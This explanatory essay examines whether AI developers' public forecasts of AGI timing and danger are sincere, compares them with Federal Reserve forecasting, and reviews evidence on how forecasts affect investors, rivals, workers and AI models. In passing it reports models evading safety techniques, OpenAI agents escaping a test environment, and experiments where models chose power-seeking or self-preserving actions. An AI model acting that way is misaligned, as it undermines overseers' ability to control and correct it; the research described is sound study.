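At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity." In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, an interview published the following week, he said he had used such dramatic language, including some terms that were "a little bit provocative," partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to feel more urgency about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive powers of a human brain.

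He was explaining his wording and did not say that he had moved his date, although some retellings present the remark as a confession that he exaggerated his forecast. In the same interview he said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible. In the week of the conference he gave a Stanford audience nearly the same date, 2030 "plus or minus a year," in a conversation that McDowell (2026) transcribed.

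His wording may still have misled people. At Stanford he said that by "singularity" he meant the era around the arrival of AGI. Others use the word for a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can predict what comes next, and they would have heard a wilder prediction than he intended.

Hassabis also had a reason to convey urgency. Later in 2026 he proposed an industry-funded US watchdog that would test the most advanced models before release and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he had spent months quietly building support for the plan. He told Axios then that AGI was "probably only a few short years away," which fits his earlier date. He was open about wanting to change what people did, but he seems to have given everyone the same forecast.

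No AI developer releases an archive of internal forecasts like the Fed's, and too few of the developers' public predictions have reached their target dates for forecast errors to show much about shading. The remaining evidence is what insiders say, what the companies stand to gain, and whether the companies tell different audiences different things.

### Amodei's warning about office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20 percent. He said that most people didn't see this coming and that the companies building the technology had a duty to be honest about it. He wanted workers and lawmakers to have time to prepare.

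He defended the warning in a January 2026 essay. He argued that when earlier technologies took over some tasks, people could move to others. But AI is improving quickly across most kinds of mental work at once, so the jobs people would move to may be disappearing too.

Outsiders will find this prediction hard to grade, because "could" isn't a probability and the forecast period runs until 2030. Amodei also hopes that people will act on the warning. If they do, and unemployment stays low, he can fairly say that the warning worked. The shading formula implies that a forecaster in that position has a reason to exaggerate. But an honest forecaster who was worried about unemployment would also speak up, so Amodei's stated reasons are consistent with either exaggeration or honesty.

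Warnings of mass unemployment can also work as advertising, since an employer who hears that AI can do half the work of junior staff may want to buy it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," which it describes as hyping its products as so good that they're bad. However, most companies that sell labor-saving software do so without predicting mass unemployment.

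### Incentives that pull both ways

At Stanford, Hassabis said that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and that there might be ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of the messaging. He did not name these peers, and he competes with them for customers and researchers.

Raising money is only one of the things a developer might want from a forecast.

| What the developer wants | Dates it would favor | Danger it would favor |
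|---|---|---|
| Investment | Sooner | Lower, unless investors take danger as a sign of power |
| Recruits | Sooner | Higher, for people who care about safety |
| New rules that suit it | Sooner | Higher |
| No new rules | Later | Lower |
| Customers who trust the product | No clear preference | Lower |
| Protection from shareholder lawsuits | Vague ones | Higher |

Expressing alarm about AI can help a developer recruit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI's dangers, had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI.

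AI developers can also benefit from sounding reassuring. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023, while running OpenAI, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. An essay he published in September 2024 specified only one downside, disruption to the labor market. He may have changed his mind as he saw how the models behaved, but by then he also had reason to reassure investors, customers and regulators.

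The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia dismissed or played down the risk of extinction from AI in 2023 and 2024. This counts against the simplest version of the theory that warnings of extinction are marketing, because if they reliably sold AI, the largest technology companies should have made them too. Alarm may still suit a smaller company that wants to stand out as the careful one.

Even if we knew which motive was strongest, we wouldn't know whether it raised or lowered the forecast. Suppose a company's honest forecast is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. It wants the chance to be zero, and cares about that as much as about accuracy (λ = 1 in the shading formula). If warnings make people more careful, each percentage point the company adds to its published figure might cut the real chance by half a point. The company would then publish 12 percent, and the real chance would be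 9 percent.

But warnings could also make things worse, for example by convincing rivals and governments that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for. If each point added to the forecast raises the real chance of disaster by a quarter of a point, the same company, with the same honest forecast of 10 percent, would publish 6 percent, and the real chance would again be 9 percent. A company that sincerely wants to prevent a disaster can therefore end up exaggerating or understating the danger, depending on the effect it expects its forecast to have.

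Critics who complain of doom marketing think Amodei overstates the danger of AI, while Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks he understates it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objects to how Amodei treats people who warn that everyone could die in his January essay, where he compares them to religious believers.

### What Anthropic told the public, officials and investors

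It is easier to check whether a company tells different people different things. Anthropic is the best case to study because on October 26, 2026, it filed to sell shares to the public. It had to describe its technology to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells stock in the United States. Its executives had already been describing the same technology to the public and to governments for years.

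#### The chance of catastrophe

In 2023, Amodei publicly put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls this the probability that AI destroys humanity, but such a catastrophe could happen without killing everyone.

Investors got a less specific warning. Anthropic wrote in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which might reduce its ability to measure whether the models do what people intend.

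There is a similar contrast on timing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be only six to 12 months away. A month later, Anthropic told investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." None of the passages Nolan and Ortutay quote from that disclosure gives a date or a probability.

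Readers of the filing disagreed about how alarming it was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of initial public offerings (IPOs). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had downplayed the danger "quite a lot," mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. They probably disagreed because they were comparing it with different things, since the filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own chief executive says in public.

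The two kinds of statement cover somewhat different questions, so that gap isn't necessarily shading toward reassurance, though it looks like it. A prospectus lists what could hurt the investment, so Anthropic describes even runaway AI as something that "could adversely affect our business." Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. Companies also don't usually attach probabilities to the risks in a prospectus, even if their executives do so in interviews.

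The length of the list is also weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Its risk section is more than four times as long as Meta's, which had 15,600 words. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people think quantum computers threaten humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

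The State of AI argues that the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than its earlier warnings were. Talking about extinction used to carry little risk for the company and helped its brand, whereas it can be held legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. But liability also gives a company a reason to mention every risk it can think of, since shareholders can't easily complain later about a danger it disclosed. After Amodei's public estimates, omitting extinction would have been riskier than including it, so Anthropic would probably have included the sentence whether or not its managers were worried.

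#### Arrival dates and rules

The best-matched pair of statements is the two versions of Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI, released at the same time on its website and in its document for the White House. The White House version was more cautious, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the company were trying to frighten the government into acting. The difference is small enough, though, that it could be the result of careless editing.

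Critics think Anthropic also tells officials too little about extinction. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads much of the company's policy work, talks about alignment in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets officials. Outsiders can't easily check this, because such meetings leave few public records. Anthropic's 2025 recommendations to the White House give the charge some support, since they had headings for national-security testing, export controls, security at AI companies, energy, government use of AI and economic effects, but none for AI that escapes human control.

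*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the related charge that Anthropic opposed particular safety rules while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. Even if true, the charge concerns what the company wants more than what it predicts. A company can sincerely think AI is dangerous and also think a particular bill is bad, or not want to be bound by it. Amodei has since called for an agency with the power to block unsafe models.

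Anthropic has been consistent about slowing AI development. In June 2026, days after confidentially starting the process of going public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as giving investors the same condition. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it.

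### Reasons to think the developers mean it

Anthropic has committed large sums to computing on the expectation of rapid progress. Mills reports commitments of $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion is about 12 years of revenue. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can quickly cut their spending. Managers who privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts.

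The commitments are weaker evidence for any particular date. They would make sense if powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2030, or if it never arrived and ordinary sales kept growing fast. They don't support the warnings about danger at all. Skeptics often ask why someone who sees a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe would keep building. Anthropic's usual answer is that others would build it anyway, and that it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. That answer is coherent, but it means the spending would look the same whether or not Amodei believed his estimate.

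Employees' statements are better evidence about danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction at around 10 percent. Fortune (2026) notes that this is close to the estimate from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom had no stake in Anthropic's reputation. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. The narrower question got the higher answer, so neither figure should be treated as precise. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development.

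Private conversations also support this. Around the end of 2023, an employee at one of the companies told a journalist that they had discussed extinction with nearly everyone relevant in very private settings, and that the concern was usually genuine. Even Coxon, who had quit in protest, described Anthropic's safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

AI lab employees chose to work at companies trying to build very powerful AI. Someone who didn't expect it until 2090 would probably have taken another job. This selection can make a whole company's forecasts too early or too alarming even if everyone says what they believe, and asking more employees won't reveal the bias.

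Insiders' views support Anthropic's worry about risk more than its official forecast on timing, since Greenblatt knew of only two people there, Amodei and Clark, who expected powerful AI that early.

Some of Anthropic's positions have clearly hurt its business. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to give the government permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. This is good evidence that the company will lose business over a principle, but only indirect evidence about its forecasts, because a company can refuse to help build autonomous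 weapons without holding any view about when AGI will arrive.

The slowdown proposal would cost Anthropic nothing unless its global competitors agreed to slow down as well, and the company could be fairly sure they wouldn't do so soon. It too looks costly, though, because it came just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

### How this compares with the Fed

Researchers can tell that any shading of the Fed's inflation projections from 2007 to 2017 was probably small, but nobody can set a similar limit for an AI developer. If Greenblatt is right about Anthropic's staff, the official date and the typical employee's could be several years apart. But that gap may reflect sincere disagreement, which sometimes occurred between Fed officials and their staff, because Amodei may be more optimistic about the pace of progress than his employees.

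The policies these forecasts assume are also unclear, as they often are in Fed officials' projections. When Amodei gives a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, he might be assuming that governments adopt the rules he wants, or that they do nothing. Two honest people at the same company could give very different numbers just because they assume different policies.

Outsiders must wait years to read the Fed's internal forecasts, but some employees of AI developers, such as Hubinger and Clark, publish their own estimates under their own names. Those estimates are scattered and cover different questions, and the people who volunteer them may not be typical. But so far they give no sign that the companies' leaders are warning the public about dangers they don't believe in. There is less evidence about predicted dates, and it doesn't rule out that an executive might choose dates from the early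 end of the range he honestly thinks possible.

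## Do AI developers' predictions change what happens?

Developers' predictions probably have a large effect on their own staff and on companies that must prepare for new models. A single forecast seems to have little effect on what the public wants from governments or whom employers plan to hire. The effects on investors and rival developers may matter most, but nobody has measured them.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments, in which researchers give a forecast to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with one that didn't get it. Observational evidence is weaker because other things besides the forecast may have caused the change that followed it. For some effects there is only an argument about how sensible people would respond. The experiments have involved workers, voters and AI models rather than investors and chief executives, who rarely let researchers randomize the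 information they receive.

### Chipmakers and Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year. Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) describes how the prediction became self-fulfilling. The name "Moore's law" embarrassed Moore for a long time. According to van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he relaxed once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress."

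A published rate of progress helps chip suppliers because they need to be ready at the same time. A new generation of chips requires new machines to print the circuits, new light-sensitive chemicals and new testing equipment, mostly from different companies. A supplier that is ready two years early or two years late has no customers. If five suppliers each have a 60 percent chance of guessing the right year, all five will guess it only 8 percent of the time. If a shared forecast raises each supplier's chance to 95 percent, all five will guess it 77 percent of the time.

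The semiconductor industry began writing these dates down in 1987. SEMATECH, a consortium of US chipmakers, developed the first roadmaps from industry-wide workshops that began that June, according to *International Technology Roadmaps*, a National Academies chapter. A national roadmap followed in the early 1990s, and an international one later in the decade.

Publishing a prediction wasn't enough to make it come true, though. In 1975 Moore slowed his from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, which over a decade multiplies the number of components by 32 instead of 1,024. Pessimistic forecasts didn't determine the outcome either. HPCwire reported that the last international roadmap forecast that shrinking transistors would stop being economical in 2021, although it also forecast that Moore's law would continue in other ways. Chipmakers have introduced denser chips since then.

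Moore's law is still the best-documented case of a forecast that coordinated an industry, but the evidence is observational. It comes mostly from historical accounts and the people involved, and there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare against. Customers would also have paid for faster chips whatever Moore had predicted.

### Investors in AI

The closest thing AI developers have to a shared roadmap is the scaling laws, which link computing power to a model's capability. Investors' beliefs can change how soon somebody pays for the computing power, and therefore when the model arrives, but they don't change the link between computing power and capability.

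Even a strong response from investors might not bring powerful AI much closer. Suppose a developer's computing power would grow fourfold a year anyway, and optimistic forecasts persuade investors to fund 10 percent more of it. That would put the developer about 25 days ahead. If forecasts doubled its computing power, a given model would arrive six months earlier. One round of funding prompted by a forecast of powerful AI in 2027 would therefore be unlikely to move its arrival from 2030 to 2027.

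Forecasts could have a much larger effect by sustaining growth in computing power for years. A developer that needs 64 times its current computing power will get there in three years if the amount quadruples every year, but in six if it only doubles.

How much investors respond to AI developers' predictions is unknown. Anthropic's large computing commitments don't settle the question, because its backers may have relied on its sales growth rather than its forecasts. Developers also tend to make bold predictions around the time they release new models, so it would be hard to separate a prediction's effect on funding or share prices from the effect of the new model.

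The link between prediction and outcome is clearer inside a company, because managers who announce a goal, as OpenAI did with its automated research intern, also control the resources for reaching it. But the announcement itself may add little, since the plan would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had kept it private.

### Rivals who race or hold back

A prediction that AI will soon be powerful could push rival developers to hurry, while a prediction that it will be dangerous could help them slow down together. In a simple example, two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. The table shows what one of them gains, in made-up units.

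| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, before any warning | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after a credible warning | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Before the warning, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The warning leads both to believe that racing is dangerous, which lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5. Each now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does better to race if its rival races. Both may therefore hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

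The same warning could backfire if rivals mainly hear that AI is worth racing for.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development so that safety could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to their companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the executives had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

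The plaintiffs argue that rivals harm consumers by agreeing to move more slowly than they would under competition, because subscriptions will be worth less. They say the coordination began earlier, and cite a July statement in which senior employees at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They don't object to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

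In the two-developer example, the plaintiffs would let each company hold back but would not let the companies assure each other that they will. Without that assurance, holding back is too risky. Amodei had anticipated this problem, and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, such talks between AI companies.

A court may reject the lawsuit's allegations. The replies on September 12 show that the heads of these companies answer one another within hours, but not that anyone slowed down. OpenAI did pause training for a second time later that month, but Fortune reported that it did so after its agents had escaped a secure test environment.

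### Workers, employers and voters

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in an experiment on how the public reacts to forecasts of automation. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group received no date.

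UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that forecasting an earlier date generally didn't make people more worried about job loss, or more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but didn't change policy views. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). A developer who names a very early date to be noticed may therefore get less attention than one who names a later date.

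The study could have missed modest effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two of them of less than six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance.

Employers who saw expert estimates of how much of a job computers could do changed their beliefs more than their plans. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers and kept 1,736 responses. They asked what share of the core tasks in each of four jobs a computer could already do. Randomly chosen advisers then saw their own answers next to estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency. Those estimates ranged from 57 percent for auditors to 100 percent for tax clerks. Nearly all the advisers had guessed too low.

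| Outcome | Effect of seeing all four estimates |
|---|---|
| Believed share of tasks a computer can do | Up 9 to 13 points, depending on the job |
| Plans to hire or dismiss staff | No detectable change |
| Expected profit growth | Up 2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | Up 0.3 points |
| Chance of planning staff training | Up about 5 points, from 76 percent |

Brüll and colleagues found no change in job advertisements either. But tax firms were short of clerks, and German rules fix many of their fees and reserve some work for licensed advisers, so employers elsewhere might react more strongly. The estimates also covered what computers could already do, while an AI company's prediction about 2030 is less certain and comes from a company with products to sell.

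Earlier experiments on workers gave mixed results. Brüll and colleagues cite one by Lergetporer and others in which workers became about five points more willing to train after learning how automatable their jobs were. In another, by Golin and Rauh, such information increased support for redistribution but had little effect on retraining. The redistribution result conflicts with Menon and Zhang's finding on policy, so the wording or the audience may matter.

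Students say they have reacted much more. In a Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey of 3,801 students, 47 percent had thought about switching majors because of AI, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 16 percent had already switched for that reason, including about a quarter of those in technology and vocational fields.

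Those figures are observational, and forecasts are only one possible cause. Between 2022 and 2025, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other jobs, so students could be responding to the job market itself. But the survey experiments may miss an effect that builds up slowly, because participants read one page, while students have heard predictions of mass automation for years.

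Three registered experiments should help answer this question, but none has reported results. For *Adapting to AI*, researchers will give undergraduates at a large state university information about AI's effects on occupations, then check student records to see who actually switches majors. The other two are *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* and *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, which involves Chinese teenagers.

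Even if students do respond to a forecast, their response could make it either more or less accurate. Suppose a chief executive predicts that AI will wipe out junior accounting jobs. If fewer students then take up accounting, fewer accountants will be unemployed and the forecast will look too gloomy. But firms that can't find junior accountants may automate faster, which would make the forecast more accurate.

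Warnings of catastrophe can raise an audience's estimate of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a Harvard book talk on extinction risk, the median estimate of the risk from AI that develops unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. People who already knew the subject shifted less. Similarly, in the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings didn't significantly change AI experts' priorities.

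### AI models that read about AI

AI models learn from internet text, some of which predicts that AI will deceive people and seize power. If a model learns from these predictions how an AI is supposed to behave, they could come true even if no person believes them.

To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only the text about AI (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

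The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between a good action and a harmful one that would help it gain power or survive. One question, inspired by the *AI 2027* scenario, was whether to build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action. The researchers wrote the added documents around the first set of questions. They took the second set from a textbook that they kept out of the documents.

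| Text about AI | Questions behind the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on stories of good behavior had a large effect, while training on stories of bad behavior had a small one that disappeared on the textbook questions. Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the harmful one half the time, and the model trained on ordinary text was close to that rate.

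Developers train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories still chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories also chose it less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may remove a behavior more easily when the model has seen many examples of it.

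OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a much more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini, and reported the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers trained models on good stories, bad stories or neither, and then trained them to reason. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models still differed in the expected order, but by less. In ordinary chat tests, the model trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the one trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

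OpenAI used only 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories, and added them late. The heavier reasoning training is a more likely cause of the weak results than the timing, since Tice and colleagues found that late additions worked well. OpenAI's researchers also suggest that any text about AI safety, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model.

A developer can use the same mechanism on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules the models were meant to follow, before the usual safety training. Two models with identical safety training could adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents described. The developer's description of how a model will behave helps make it behave that way, so the forecast also sets a target.

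This evidence gives little support to the worry that developers' warnings teach AI to misbehave. The 14-point improvement came from removing discussion of AI in novels, films, news and research all together, and developers' forecasts are a tiny part of that material.

### Anthropic's warning about hacking

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company predicted in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe." It held the model back from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could repair their software first.

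Six weeks later, Anthropic reported that the partners and its own staff had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. But volunteers who maintain free software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic later said it would shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting patches installed.

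Most of this early patching is weak evidence of the warning's effect, because the partners also had the model. Companies without access provide better evidence. For *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, Alspach (2026) interviewed security consultants, who said that boards of directors were now listening and that many clients had first rushed to patch faster and later rethought their whole approach. Progress varied a lot between companies. Consultants who sell security services have a reason to describe a big shift, but the rush came right after the announcement, so the warning probably changed behavior.

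#### What a quiet aftermath would mean

Suppose there had been only four major attacks in the year after Anthropic's warning. Patching might have prevented 16 of 20 attacks, or there might have been only four anyway and Anthropic had exaggerated. The count would be the same in both cases. People still argue about the Year 2000 computer bug for the same reason. Engineers spent years fixing it, and then little went wrong.

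Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find large numbers of serious flaws is easier to check than its prediction of severe harm, because security experts could test it without waiting for an attack. They, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. The model therefore found flaws reliably but overrated many of them. If patching prevents severe harm, it will be hard to tell whether that prediction was right.

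The press makes successful warnings even harder to see. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, looked at news coverage of a flaw in a program called Struts. None of the national outlets he tracked covered the patch in March 2017. The credit bureau Equifax didn't install it, and attackers later used the flaw to steal data on 147 million Americans. The typical outlet then devoted 16 of every 1,000 stories to the breach.

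In October 2026, a researcher working with an OpenAI model found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites whose language is known. Attackers were using them before the patch came out on October 21. The security company Qualys counted 167 million copies of PHP on its customers' systems, and 12 hours after disclosure about one in a thousand had the update. Finland took government websites offline.

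That doesn't prove Anthropic right either. Scroxton (2026) reports in *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report* that the discovery and exploitation of software flaws had been surging before Mythos, so attacks might have increased without any new model. Faster patching can also help attackers. Ward explains that AI can now work out from a patch which flaw it fixes and how to exploit it, so each patch is useful to attackers until people install it. A warning that makes companies publish patches faster than their customers can install them could therefore cause some of the attacks it was meant to prevent. The warning probably still prevented more attacks than it caused, since attackers with similar models would have found many of these flaws anyway.

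### Where the pass-through is probably large

| Who responds | Best evidence | Likely pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Observation | Large, though the plan matters more than its publication |
| Software companies warned of hacking | Observation | Large on patching, unknown on attacks |
| Investors and suppliers | Observation of chipmakers, argument for AI | Unknown, probably positive |
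| Rival developers | Argument | Unknown, even in direction |
| Employers and voters | Experiment | Small for a single forecast |
| Students | Observation | Unknown, possibly large |
| AI models | Experiment | Small for text about bad behavior, larger for text about good behavior |

Staff and perhaps investors help make an AI company's prediction of rapid progress come true, while people who believe its prediction of harm try to prevent that harm. A company that is equally good at both kinds of forecast could therefore have a better record on progress than on harm.

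## Rules that let outsiders check an interested forecaster

### Opening the files later

The Fed releases its staff forecasts after five years, so researchers could compare them with policymakers' published inflation projections and measure the small gap between the two.

Publishing records of meetings changes how people behave in them, even when the records are released years later. In 1993 the Fed disclosed that it had kept transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, and it agreed to publish them with a five-year lag. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that officials then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found more conformity among newer members, but those members came better prepared, and the improvement in preparation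 seemed to be the larger effect.

An AI developer could keep a similar archive. Every quarter, a fixed group of employees would answer the same questions with probabilities, such as how long a task the company's best model will be able to complete a year from now, or how likely a serious accident is. The company would seal the answers and publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Nobody could work out the answers from a properly made hash. When the company unsealed the file, outsiders could confirm that it was the original, because changing even one digit would change the hash.

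A hash doesn't prove that a company sealed only one forecast file. With four yes-or-no questions, the company could seal 16 files covering every combination of answers and later open only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, it would have to announce in advance how many files existed and open all of them on schedule. An outside custodian would make these rules easier to enforce.

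A five-year delay in releasing forecasts is probably too long for AI. Within months, Ryan Greenblatt roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. A 2026 forecast released in 2031 would come too late to affect how much anyone trusted the company in between. A two-year delay would help, but it would reveal more to rivals and make employees more careful about what they wrote. Lawyers would also object, because if the archive held a 20 percent estimate for a serious accident and the accident happened, the victims would want to use it in court. A company that foresaw this might stop estimating such risks.

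### Publishing more, or publishing less

The Fed is now reconsidering how much it should forecast in public. Bernanke (2025), in *Improving Fed communications*, argued that it should forecast more, noting that almost every other major central bank publishes a single forecast with its interest-rate decisions. The Fed tried to agree on one in 2012 but gave up, because 19 officials spread around the country couldn't settle on a process that fit into a two-day meeting. It publishes their separate projections instead, without the assumptions behind them. When the median inflation projection rises, outsiders can't tell whether officials are worried about wages, oil or something else.

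Bernanke proposed a quarterly *Economic Review*, released with the rate decision, in which the Fed's staff would publish their own forecast. Policymakers would comment on it but wouldn't have to approve it, which is roughly how the European Central Bank works. The staff would state their assumptions and sometimes add alternative scenarios. In mid-2021, for example, the Fed could have said that it expected the rise in inflation to be temporary and described what it would do if inflation lasted. When inflation did last, outsiders could have held the Fed to that plan.

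A smaller part of Bernanke's proposal would help outsiders most. Policymakers already tell the staff in writing whether they agree with the staff forecast, and they explain their own projections. The Fed keeps these answers confidential for five years. Bernanke would publish an anonymous summary of them right away, so researchers could see where policymakers disagree with the staff.

Some staff worry that they would be less frank with the committee if the public could read their forecast. Bernanke answers that the published forecast could stay close to current government policy, while the staff explored sensitive possibilities, such as a large tax change, in internal scenarios. That might protect frankness, but the public would see only the less sensitive numbers. Researchers would also lose a main forecast written for the committee alone, because it would have a public audience from the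 start.

Money and Banking proposes going further by publishing each named official's interest-rate path next to the same official's forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth. Outsiders could then see whose reading of the economy had held up. But each official would also have a public reputation to manage, and so a new reason to shade their forecasts.

#### Warsh's case for saying less

In June 2026, at Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chairman, the Federal Open Market Committee dropped its guidance about future interest rates, and Warsh submitted no projections. He told reporters that submitting them was "not helpful in the conduct of policy," according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), but he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs.

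Warsh (2026) set out the reasons in his August speech *In Our Time*. One is that officials who publish their expected interest rates make "quasi-commitments" that leave them less free to change course. The other is a danger that Morris and colleagues described and Warsh calls a hall of mirrors, in which a central bank looks to markets for news and finds its own views reflected back. He also declined to publish a rule for how he would respond to new data, because he doesn't think economists understand the economy well enough to write a reliable one.

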